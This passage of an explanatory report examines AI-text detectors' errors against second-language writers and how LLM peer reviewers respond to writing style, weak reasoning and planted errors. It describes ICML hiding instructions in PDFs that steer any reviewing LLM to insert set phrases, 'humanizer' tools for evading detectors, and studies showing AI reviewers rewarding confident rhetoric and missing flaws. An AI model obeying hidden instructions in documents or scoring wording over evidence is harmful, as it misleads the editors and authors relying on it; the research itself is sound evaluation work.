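Comparing polished and unpolished versions of the flawed papers would therefore take about 450 reviewers, and comparing the sound versions would take more. Each of the *BMJ* papers had between 418 and 522 reviewers, so a large journal or conference could run such an experiment. A smaller experiment could easily find no effect even if polishing hid one in five of the errors that reviewers now catch.

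## AI-text detectors and writers whose first language is not English

The AI scores at *Organization Science* came from an AI-text detector, and some conferences now use such scores to make decisions about individual papers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 one track of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for substantial AI use. One wrong score has little effect on an estimate of AI use across thousands of papers, but it can lead an editor to accuse an author of misconduct. Early tests suggested that most wrong scores went to people writing in a second language.

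### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word and n is the number of words. Suppose the words of a four-word sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is about 3.2. If the author replaces the last word with a rarer one whose probability is 0.002, the product falls to 0.0001 and the perplexity rises to 10. LLMs mostly generate words to which they assign high probabilities, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing.

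People also write predictable text. A scientist with a limited English vocabulary may write "the results were very good" where a native speaker would write "the results were striking", and the plainer sentence will usually be more predictable to a language model. Stock academic phrases such as "further research is needed" are predictable whoever writes them.

Some detectors try to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of each word with the probabilities of the alternatives that a language model could have produced in the same place. After "the patient was admitted to the", almost anyone would write "hospital", so the high probability of that word is weak evidence of AI writing. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity under one model by a measure of how unlikely the predictions of a second, closely related model are under the first. An unusual topic raises both numbers,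 so it does not automatically make a text look human.

Trained classifiers learn from large collections of texts labelled as human or AI, and can pick up any pattern that separates the two. The maker of Pangram, the classifier that *Organization Science* used, trains it on human texts paired with closely matching LLM texts, and uses human texts that are easy to mistake for AI writing to reduce false positives. How fairly a classifier treats second-language writers therefore depends partly on how much of their writing is in the training set. Companies disclose few details about how their detectors work. The research group Epoch AI describes the commercial detector GPTZero as relying on perplexity, while Saha and colleagues describe it as a neural classifier.

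All these methods produce a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher cut-off reduces the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged, but makes the detector miss more AI text.

### The evidence of bias in 2023

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) first raised the charge of bias in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven popular detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were wrongly flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

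The essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. To test whether vocabulary was responsible, the team asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average flagging rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

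The rewriting tests are more convincing than the original comparison, whose two sets of essays also differed in task and in the writers' ages. But ChatGPT had simplified the American essays, so the detectors may have been picking up traces of an LLM. That cannot explain the TOEFL result, because the detectors flagged those essays less often after an LLM had edited them.

Liang and colleagues also found signs that the problem could reach scientific papers. They measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023 and submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, meaning they were more predictable, even after the team accounted for review scores (p = 0.033). This does not show that detectors flagged the abstracts.

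The detectors were also easy to fool. The team had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays, and detection rates fell from 100% to 13% after a second prompt asked for more literary language. In 2023, a student who cheated this way could therefore be less likely to be flagged than an honest student who wrote in plain English.

The study was a small pilot, as its authors acknowledge, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, but its result still shapes the discussion. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical students, reports median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native speakers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experimental studies. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely as a native speaker to be falsely accused on a single submission. That ratio applies to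 the detectors in those six studies, and a better detector might have very different rates.

### Results from newer detectors

AI-text detectors need not be biased against non-native English speakers. Jiang, a research scientist at the testing company ETS, and colleagues trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The detectors recognized ChatGPT's essays with nearly 100% accuracy, and the team also checked whether they were fair to native and non-native speakers. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) contrasts Liang and colleagues' small dataset with evidence that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased. A likely reason is that a detector trained on essays by both groups can learn that people often write plain English. Detectors trained on exam essays might do worse on research papers, though.

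Second-language writing does not always have low perplexity. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native speakers had higher entropy on average than those by native speakers, meaning they were less predictable to a language model. A detector that flags predictable text would then be less likely to flag the non-native speakers' essays. One possible reason for the higher entropy is that Czech words have many endings, and a wrong ending is hard to predict.

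Text length may matter too. After the 2023 study, Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Turnitin was evaluating its own product, but the result fits the general rule that longer texts give a detector more evidence.

Independent tests confirm that the best commercial detectors now make few mistakes. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres (news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews) and had four LLMs write matching versions. Pangram flagged no human novels or résumés and less than 1% of the human texts in every other genre. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, had false positive rates below 2.5%. RoBERTa, an open-source classifier that OpenAI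 trained to recognize GPT-2's output, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts, depending on the genre. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much AI text.

Epoch AI tested newer versions of the detectors, from June 2026, on text that included scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 165 human passages by scientists, and Originality.ai flagged one. A detector that flagged none of the 165 could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 2%, and the evidence is weaker than the count suggests because several passages came from each author.

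Neither test compared native with non-native writers, so low average error rates could hide a higher rate for one group. If second-language authors wrote 10% of a sample and a detector wrongly flagged 5% of their texts and nobody else's, the overall rate would be only 0.5%. Some recent evidence suggests a gap remains. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems were more likely to label essays by learners of English as AI-written. *BAID* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for measuring detector bias across several groups of writers, notes that research on such bias is still sparse.

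Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering cannot remove the problem entirely. The total variation distance measures how far apart two kinds of writing are, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. For any detector that looks only at the text:

share of AI text caught − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Suppose the distance between one group's writing and AI writing is 0.9. A detector that catches 95% of AI text must then wrongly flag at least 5% of that group's texts. For a group at a distance of 0.99, the minimum is zero, so the same detector can be unfair even if its design has no flaws.

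The inequality is sound, but it does not establish how much any real group's writing overlaps with AI writing. The near-zero error rates on long human passages suggest that the overlap is small for many writers. The overlap is probably much larger for text that a person wrote and an LLM polished, because both contributed to the wording.

### Human editing and detector scores

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares each document with an edited version of itself. This avoids a basic weakness of comparing groups of writers, who may also write about different things. The 135,389 pairs of documents came from a professional editing service, and each pair contains a non-native speaker's original and the version that a native-speaking editor returned. About half were academic papers and more than a third were application essays. The company allowed its editors to use AI to check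 for mechanical errors, such as wrong punctuation, but not to rewrite anything.

The editing was moderate. In a typical document, the characters that editors added and deleted totaled 17.5% of the original length. Average sentence length fell from 24.4 to 23.5 words, and words became very slightly longer.

The team ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. The main analysis covers 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, before LLM use became widespread, so nearly every flag was a false positive. The table shows eight of the detectors:

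| Detector | Method | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | comparison | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | comparison | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | comparison | 0.6% | 0.3% |
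| Binoculars | comparison | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits pushed the detectors' scores in opposite directions. The share of documents flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose by 6.4 percentage points, or about 6,700 documents, while the share flagged by MAGE fell by more than half. An author who paid for editing would therefore have been more likely to face suspicion from a journal editor using Fast-DetectGPT, and less likely to face it from one using MAGE. The shifts were usually larger in more heavily edited documents. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. Still, the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes for any detector.

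The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the changes. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cut-off for all of them. A detector that flags every document may just need a higher cut-off. The choice of cut-off also affects the change in false-positive rates, because that change depends on how many documents cross the cut-off, although Park and colleagues say it has no effect. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different rates for the same years, such as 21.9% and 8.9% for MAGE.

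A low false-positive rate in this study can also be misleading, because the study included no AI-written texts and so didn't test whether detectors catch them. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, but a detector that never flagged anything would have had an even lower rate. When Saha and colleagues set Binoculars' cut-off to avoid false positives, it caught only 14% to 22% of the AI-generated reviews in their harder test.

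The 93.1% figure for RoBERTa deserves particular caution. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, also used OpenAI's RoBERTa detector with a cut-off of 0.5, and it flagged only 1.7% of about 60,000 Reddit posts (1.9% in forums for autistic people and 1.5% in general forums, a small but statistically significant difference). Reddit posts are very different from academic manuscripts, but such a large gap suggests that differences in how the two teams set up the detector may also have contributed.

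The study shows that the scores of several detectors depend on how polished the English is, even when the author and content stay the same. It did not include papers originally written by native speakers, so it cannot show whether the detectors treat native and non-native speakers differently. It also did not test Pangram, GPTZero or any other commercial detector, so it provides no evidence about the tools that journals are most likely to buy. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which has an interest in the subject because its customers want to avoid false accusations.

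### How many accusations would be wrong

The chance that a flag is wrong depends on the detector's false-positive rate and on how many submissions are AI-written. If a journal receives 1,000 submissions, 300 of them AI-written, a detector that catches 95% of those will flag 285. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 7 of the 700 human-written papers, so about 2% of its 292 flags are wrong. If the false-positive rate were instead 25.2%, as with Fast-DetectGPT, it would wrongly flag about 176 papers, or 38% of 461 flags.

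| AI-written papers per 1,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 285 | 7 | 2% |
| 300 | 25.2% | 285 | 176 | 38% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | 10 | 34% |

In the last row, the detector is as good as in the first, but a third of its flags are wrong because few submissions are AI-written. An editor therefore needs more than the false-positive rate to judge how far to trust a flag.

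The risk of a false flag grows with repeated checks. If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each text and its errors are independent, an author who submits five texts has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this pattern in essays submitted before ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave them an "AI" label, but the rates rose when the researchers counted all the essays in an application, and rose much more when they also counted "mixed" labels, for texts that seem partly human and partly AI.

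### Rules that allow polishing

The calculations above assume that every paper is either human-written or AI-written. Most papers written with LLMs fall in between, and many journals and conferences have rules that treat these cases differently. ICLR 2026, for example, let reviewers use LLMs to polish their reviews but required them to write the content themselves. To enforce such a rule, a detector must distinguish polished text from generated text.

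Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors can do this. They took 3,499 peer reviews from 2013 to 2017 and had LLMs polish them, with instructions to preserve the meaning. They also had LLMs write reviews of the same papers, some from scratch and some by expanding a list of points from a human review. Pangram and GPTZero, the best of the five detectors, recognized most of the generated reviews. But in the harder test, which used newer LLMs and more varied prompts, they labelled the permitted, polished reviews as follows:

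| Detector | "Human" | "Mixed" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 74.7% | 22.2% | 3.1% |
| GPTZero | 10.5% | 86.1% | 3.4% |

A conference that punished only "AI" labels would wrongly accuse about 3% of the reviewers who had followed the rule. If it also punished "mixed" labels, it would wrongly accuse 25% of them with Pangram and almost 90% with GPTZero. The rate for "AI" labels alone also depended on which LLM polished the review. With Pangram, it ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 5.5% for Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model.

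Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews, so a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That figure assumes that every reviewer used an LLM to polish their writing, so it is too high for Pangram, which flagged none of the reviews people wrote without help. If a third of reviewers used one, the total would be about 750, which is still far too many errors for a tool used to bring misconduct charges.

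Some of the results matter especially to people writing in a second language. To imitate reviewers who write in their own language and use machine translation, the researchers translated English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back. For every language and pair of translation tools, Pangram labelled at least 1% of the resulting texts as AI-written. The researchers also accepted every suggestion from the writing aid Grammarly on 100 reviews, and Pangram labelled 11 of them "mixed" and none "AI".

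Some reviewers might run a polished review through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to escape detection, but this can make the review more likely to be flagged. In a test with easier examples, humanizing raised the share of polished reviews that GPTZero labeled "AI" from 3.0% to 65.6%. Pangram also flagged polished reviews as AI-written more often when the team attached the paper or did not tell the LLM to preserve the content. This was partly justified, because with those prompts the LLM sometimes added criticisms that the reviewer had never made.

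These rates apply to reviews of about 350 words and may not carry over to full papers. Pangram splits longer texts into sections. If each section of a polished paper had an independent 3% chance of being labeled "AI", two particular sections would both get that label in only about one in 1,100 papers. A paper with most of its sections flagged would then almost certainly contain a lot of generated text, which would support the NeurIPS rejections. But errors may not be independent, because an author whose style resembles an LLM's in one section probably writes the same way in the next. Nobody has measured how strong this correlation is for second-language authors.

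ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, detected AI use in peer reviews without analyzing style. It hid instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers, telling any LLM that processed the paper to include two particular phrases in its review. This caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs, and people checked every case by hand. The method does not penalize reviewers for how they write English, but it misses those who notice the phrases and delete them.

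### Who pays when a detector stands in for a quality check

Better detectors have changed who faces the greatest risk of a false accusation. In 2023, detectors falsely flagged plain English by second-language writers, and rewriting the text with ChatGPT reduced these errors. Pangram now rarely flags unpolished human text, but authors increase their risk when they use an LLM to correct their English. Both kinds of error mainly affect second-language writers, who have the most to gain from polishing.

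Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that LLMs were used in 85% of 2025 biomedical papers from South Korea and 28% of those from the United Kingdom. As a rough illustration, if LLMs had only polished the text of these papers and a detector wrongly flagged 3.1% of polished texts, it would wrongly flag about 2.6% of all South Korean papers and 0.9% of British ones. Even if the gap exists partly because native speakers are better at removing signs of LLM use, the outcome would be no fairer, because authors who can hide those signs from researchers may also be able to hide them from an editor's detector.

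People who set out to deceive can make AI-written text harder to detect. When Epoch AI gave LLMs five passages by a scientist and asked for a new one in the same style, the three commercial detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the new passages. They missed at most 1% of the scientific passages that the LLMs wrote from a basic prompt.

Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the words, not whether the experiment took place, the sample was biased or the conclusion follows from the data. A researcher can fabricate a dataset and write the paper by hand without being flagged. Another can run a careful trial in Seoul, have an LLM tidy the English and be flagged for it. Heavily AI-written papers were rejected more often at *Organization Science*, but that average cannot show whether a particular paper is sound. If an editor uses detector scores to screen for quality, the researcher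 in Seoul faces rejection or an accusation, and readers lose a sound result and may get the fabricated one.

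## AI reviewers and the effect of style on their scores

LLMs now act as AI reviewers when someone, such as a conference organiser or a human reviewer who is short of time, asks them to review or score a paper. If AI reviewers respond to wording as well as evidence, authors may get higher scores by having an LLM rewrite their papers, without improving the research.

### How many reviews LLMs write

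The best-known estimate of AI use in peer review comes from ICLR 2026, which received about 75,000 reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the detector Pangram labelled 21% of them as AI-generated and found signs of LLM editing or partial generation in a further 39%. ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use LLMs only for polishing, so about one review in five seems to have broken them.

Polished reviews that Pangram mistook for generated ones cannot explain much of the 21%. Even if all the ICLR reviewers who didn't generate their reviews had polished them with an LLM, the 3.1% error rate from Saha and colleagues' harder test would lower the true share of generated reviews only to about 18%. Pangram probably also missed some generated reviews, since senior colleagues could see reviewers' names and anyone who broke the rule had a reason to disguise it.

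Earlier figures are lower. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flagged 15% of the reviews for ICLR 2024 and 2025 (9,775 of 64,816) as AI-assisted, and 18.5% of those for NeurIPS 2023 and 2024. They looked for words that LLMs favour, a different method from Pangram's, so we can't use the figures to measure growth in AI use. Journals outside computer science, including *Organization Science*, also receive AI-written reviews.

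Organisers also use LLMs openly. ICLR 2025 gave reviewers an AI tool that pointed out problems in their reviews. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, mentions that two leading economics societies have agreed with the company Refine.ink to add its AI assessments to their journals' submission process.

### What changes in AI-written reviews

Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 ICLR 2026 reviews of 9,000 papers. For each paper, Pangram classed one review as entirely human-written and one as entirely AI-written. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. The gap is 0.3 points, or about 7%, though the study's abstract describes it as a full point.

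Both reviews in each pair judged the same paper, so differences between papers cannot explain the gap. But people who have an LLM write their review may also be more lenient or less careful, which might explain it. The effect on any one paper is small. If one of a paper's four reviewers submits an AI review that is 0.3 points too generous, the paper's average score rises by less than 0.1 points.

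Human and AI reviews also emphasized different things. GPT-4o sorted the strengths and weaknesses in each review into categories. Human reviewers named clarity as a weakness 58% more often than AI reviews and commented on the research's relevance 32% more often. AI reviews mentioned reproducibility 136% more often and scalability 84% more often. Because an LLM did the sorting, some of the difference could come from how it classifies other LLMs' prose.

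Wu, Zhang and colleagues analysed 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2016 and 2025. ICLR reviews became longer after LLMs arrived. Sentence structure also became more alike among reviewers who reported different levels of confidence in their judgement. In AI-assisted ICLR reviews, more of the text summarised the paper and less of it discussed the paper's originality and clarity.

This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The team compared the topics covered in AI-assisted reviews with those in reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, written before ChatGPT, so anything else that changed at the conferences in between would look like an effect of AI. At NeurIPS the differences were slight, and AI-assisted reviews there devoted less space to summaries. The study is also inconsistent on replicability, which AI-assisted reviewers neglect according to one passage and emphasise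 according to another. Abdulhai and colleagues' finding on reproducibility supports the second claim.

### The same papers in native and non-native wording

An experiment shows that some kinds of wording matter a good deal to AI reviewers, even though the AI reviews at ICLR discussed clarity less than human ones did. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, spread evenly over 21 subject areas. They removed the authors' names and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in four ways, with instructions to leave every claim, number and citation unchanged.

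Two of the versions imitated native and non-native English. The non-native version had to be grammatical and publishable but use a narrower range of words, set phrases and sentence patterns. The other two differed in how confident they sounded. One used more "boosters", which are words that express certainty, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", and fewer hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". The other did the reverse. Where one original sentence says that studying an effect "is challenging", the confident version says it "poses a clear methodological challenge" and the hedged version says it "appears challenging".

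Six LLMs then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The team counted a score above 4.5 as acceptance.

Native-like wording made no significant difference to the overall scores given by any of the six AI reviewers. Depending on the reviewer, the native version scored higher 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native one. Four of the six gave the native version slightly better marks for clarity.

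A null result could mean that the rewrites were too subtle, so the team tested this by telling the AI reviewers to give weight to linguistic style. Four of the six then significantly preferred the native version, and GPT-5.5 scored it higher 6.8 times as often. The experiment could therefore detect a style bias in at least some of the reviewers, and it found none under ordinary instructions.

We still can't conclude much from this result about manuscripts in uneven English, because the non-native versions contained no mistakes. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues had given human reviewers much rougher prose. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested something closer to a corrected paper that still has a plain vocabulary.

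### The same papers in confident and hedged wording

Confidence made a clear difference. All six AI reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hedged one, between 1.3 and 7.0 times as often:

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged | Average scores (confident / hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
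| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% | 6.1 / 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.0 / 7.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted about 106 of the 504 papers only in the confident version and 14 only in the hedged one. Its average scores for the two versions differed by only 0.4 points, but they were close to the cut-off, where a small change in score changes many decisions. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision, but this doesn't show that they are resistant to style, because they scored nearly every paper well above the cut-off, including the half that ICLR had rejected.

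The ratios make the effect look larger than it is, because they leave out ties. GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score 72% of the time.

All six AI reviewers gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, but only three gave them higher marks for clarity.

Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. The six AI reviewers also scored the original papers. All six scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Claude and Gemini scored the confident versions significantly below the originals. Gemini's average fell from 5.29 for the originals to 4.74 for the confident versions, a bigger drop than from confident to hedged, so rewriting itself may have hurt these papers. For example, the rewritten versions left out every mention of an appendix.

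Editing single words had much the same effect. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three LLMs the team tested, but removing the boosters instead significantly lowered only Claude's. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes a similar test in which cautious rewrites lost 0.39 points on average, while neutral and bold ones scored about the same as the originals.

### How much of the effect is noise, and how much is meaning

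An AI reviewer can score the same paper differently on different runs. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each LLM review 10 papers 10 times. The standard deviation of a paper's scores ranged from 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini. Reviewing two versions of a paper once each with Gemini would therefore not reliably detect a 0.2-point difference between them.

Random variation favours neither version, so it cannot produce a consistent preference over 504 papers, but it does increase the number of decisions that change. Claude accepted 7.5% of papers only in the native version and 8.5% only in the non-native one, even though neither wording had an advantage. The effect of confident wording is therefore better measured by the difference between the 21.0% of papers accepted only in the confident version and the 2.8% accepted only in the other, a net gain of about 18 percentage points.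 Gemini's net gain is only 5 points, and most of its changed decisions probably had nothing to do with confidence.

A more serious objection is that hedging changes what a paper claims. "The treatment may reduce pain" is a weaker claim than "the treatment reduces pain", and a reviewer might reasonably conclude from it that the evidence is thinner. The hedged versions were also extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Few scientists would write a paper with that many hedges, so the experiment probably overstates the penalty for ordinary caution.

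The team used software to check that the versions kept the original meaning. On a 0-to-1 measure of factual agreement with the original, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935, so hedging words explain over half of the gap.

Still, every version was meant to report the same experiments and numbers. A reviewer who judged soundness by the results would have had little reason to change that score just because the wording was less confident.

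Trends in engineering abstracts and at *Organization Science* suggest that LLMs remove cautious wording when they polish text. If AI reviewers penalise hedging, they will favour authors who let an LLM remove it over authors who describe their uncertainty accurately. The experiment does not show how large that advantage is at the levels of hedging found in real papers.

There is no sign that confident wording helped weak papers more than strong ones. Claude scored the confident version higher for 44% of the accepted papers and 37% of the rejected ones, and the hedged version higher for 6% and 5%, respectively. If everyone wrote confidently, Claude would give both groups higher scores. The harm comes when only some do, because a weak paper written overconfidently can then outscore a better one written carefully.

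### Telling the AI reviewer to be strict

An obvious remedy is to tell the AI reviewer to ignore presentation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* They started with 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six ranges of human scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote them to vary six aspects of presentation in opposite directions, such as making the claims stronger or weaker and the language simpler or more complex. Together with some combined rewrites, this gave 4,200 manuscripts. Five LLMs reviewed them under a standard and a strict set of instructions.

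The strict instructions required concrete evidence for a high rating and said not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. They lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently reduce sensitivity to wording. Averaged over the six dimensions, the score gap between the two opposite versions of a paper was 0.27 points under the standard instructions and 0.34 under the strict ones.

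Similarly, when Macharla Vasu and colleagues simplified Claude's instructions in two ways, its preference for confident papers stayed about as strong. AI reviewers give style more weight when asked to, but asking them to disregard it seems to have much less effect.

Li and colleagues also found that more cautious statements about a paper's novelty lowered its score by 0.35 points on average. More sophisticated vocabulary and syntax changed scores by less than 0.02 points on average in either direction, so complex prose is unlikely to earn a better AI review. However, Kousha and Thelwall, cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found that in many fields ChatGPT's evaluations were more closely tied to complexity than experts' were. Kousha and Thelwall compared different papers, where complex prose may accompany other features, while Li and colleagues compared versions of the same paper.

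Papers with low initial AI scores tended to score higher after rewriting, and those with high initial scores tended to score lower. Some of this is probably chance, because a paper that gets an unusually low score on one run will usually score higher on the next, even if its wording doesn't change. In many of the comparisons, low-scoring papers scored higher whichever way the LLM had rewritten them, which fits this explanation. When Li and colleagues grouped the papers by human scores instead, weaker papers were no more responsive to rewriting than stronger ones.

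Li and colleagues' rewrites preserved the research less strictly than those of Macharla Vasu and colleagues. The LLMs could reorganise the text, rewrite captions and change how tables presented results, and the automatic checks covered mainly structural items such as citations, code and cross-references. Some of the score changes may therefore reflect real differences in what a reader would learn. Li and colleagues also cite several other studies in which rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores without changing the reported evidence.

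### Checking one claim at a time

Style has less influence when the task is narrower. Wu, Ho and colleagues gave 11 LLMs a claim and a table or figure from a paper, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim. Each claim had two versions of the evidence, the real one and one altered to contradict the claim. The team then had another LLM polish the claims and compared the answers.

Accuracy mostly held, and the few statistically significant changes were concentrated in a small number of LLMs. Among the larger models, Gemma 4 had the biggest drop. The share of claims it judged correctly against both pieces of evidence fell from 61% to 56% after a request for a more cautious tone. At baseline, even the best LLM got both answers right for only 62% of the claims, and the smallest ones did far worse. All 11 were open-weight models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

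The team ran each question 10 times and recorded how often the LLM answered "supported". Hedged wording raised that share for every LLM, even when the evidence contradicted the claim, where the rise was 2 to 9 percentage points. Most LLMs gave nearly the same answer every time, so a shift of this size seldom changed the verdict, but it could matter more in borderline cases.

Cautious wording therefore lowers a paper's overall score but makes a single claim look better supported. "About 50%" is easier to support than "46.6%" but less impressive, which may explain both effects. Requests to make the text more convincing to reviewers did not generally make contradicted claims look better supported. This is mildly encouraging for the problem of polished but unsound papers, because it suggests that persuasive wording would influence an AI tool less if the tool checked each claim against the data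 than if it gave the paper an overall score.

### Finding planted errors

An AI reviewer that is swayed by style could still be useful if it finds flaws that people miss. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 openly available psychology papers, 10 in each. They came from a list of 62 types, covering statistics, measurement, causal reasoning and how far a result generalises. The first set was so easy that the LLMs found nearly everything, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting a sentence instead of inserting a mistake. Another LLM then judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors. The table shows six of the 11 systems and settings:

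| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments on the 10 papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together, the systems found 93 of the errors. Running the same LLM three times added nothing, but combining different LLMs helped a lot because they missed different errors. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, found some errors that none of the general-purpose LLMs did.

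The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the study was preregistered and that all measures and exclusions were reported. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, and a careful reviewer would ask. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error escaping all 11 would have been under 2%. They evidently share a tendency to overlook missing information. This seriously limits their ability to detect bad research, since a paper can hide a flaw by not mentioning it. An auditor with access to the code and logs could sometimes see what the manuscript leaves out.

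Litvak made the errors harder until the systems began to miss some, so the 71% is not a general success rate. Nobody knows how closely the final set resembles the mistakes in real papers, and Litvak spot-checked the 100 errors instead of verifying them all by hand. A study by Nguyen and colleagues, which Litvak cites, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and its best system found 71.6% of them.

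GPT-5.5 found seven of the 10 planted errors, but it wrote about 51 comments on each paper. This result is not directly comparable with the 29% of major errors that human reviewers found in the first *BMJ* paper, because the errors were different and people do not list every flaw they notice.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unknown how many of those 51 comments were right. Some may point to real faults in the original papers. If half were wrong, an editor would have to separate about 25 mistaken criticisms per paper from the correct ones. The systems that found more errors generally also made more comments, which may explain some of their advantage.

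### Errors in a paper's reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, came to a much bleaker conclusion. They tested whether the review became more critical, not whether it mentioned the error.

The study started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language technology. An LLM traced how each paper's results supported its conclusions and how those conclusions supported its main finding. It then broke one of these links by overstating the finding (for instance, by presenting a correlation as a cause), adding a result that the experiments did not support, or weakening a number so that the conclusion no longer followed. In one paper, it changed a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807 but left the conclusion the same.

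For comparison, the researchers also made harmless edits, such as switching between British and American spelling, adding small grammatical errors or moving tables. They measured how much each kind of edit changed the reviews' scores, share of positive statements and number of comments on soundness.

None of the 12 AI reviewers the researchers ranked responded significantly more to the broken logic than to the harmless edits. The method could detect a difference, since all three measures did so when the researchers simulated a reviewer that noticed each error and lowered its score slightly.

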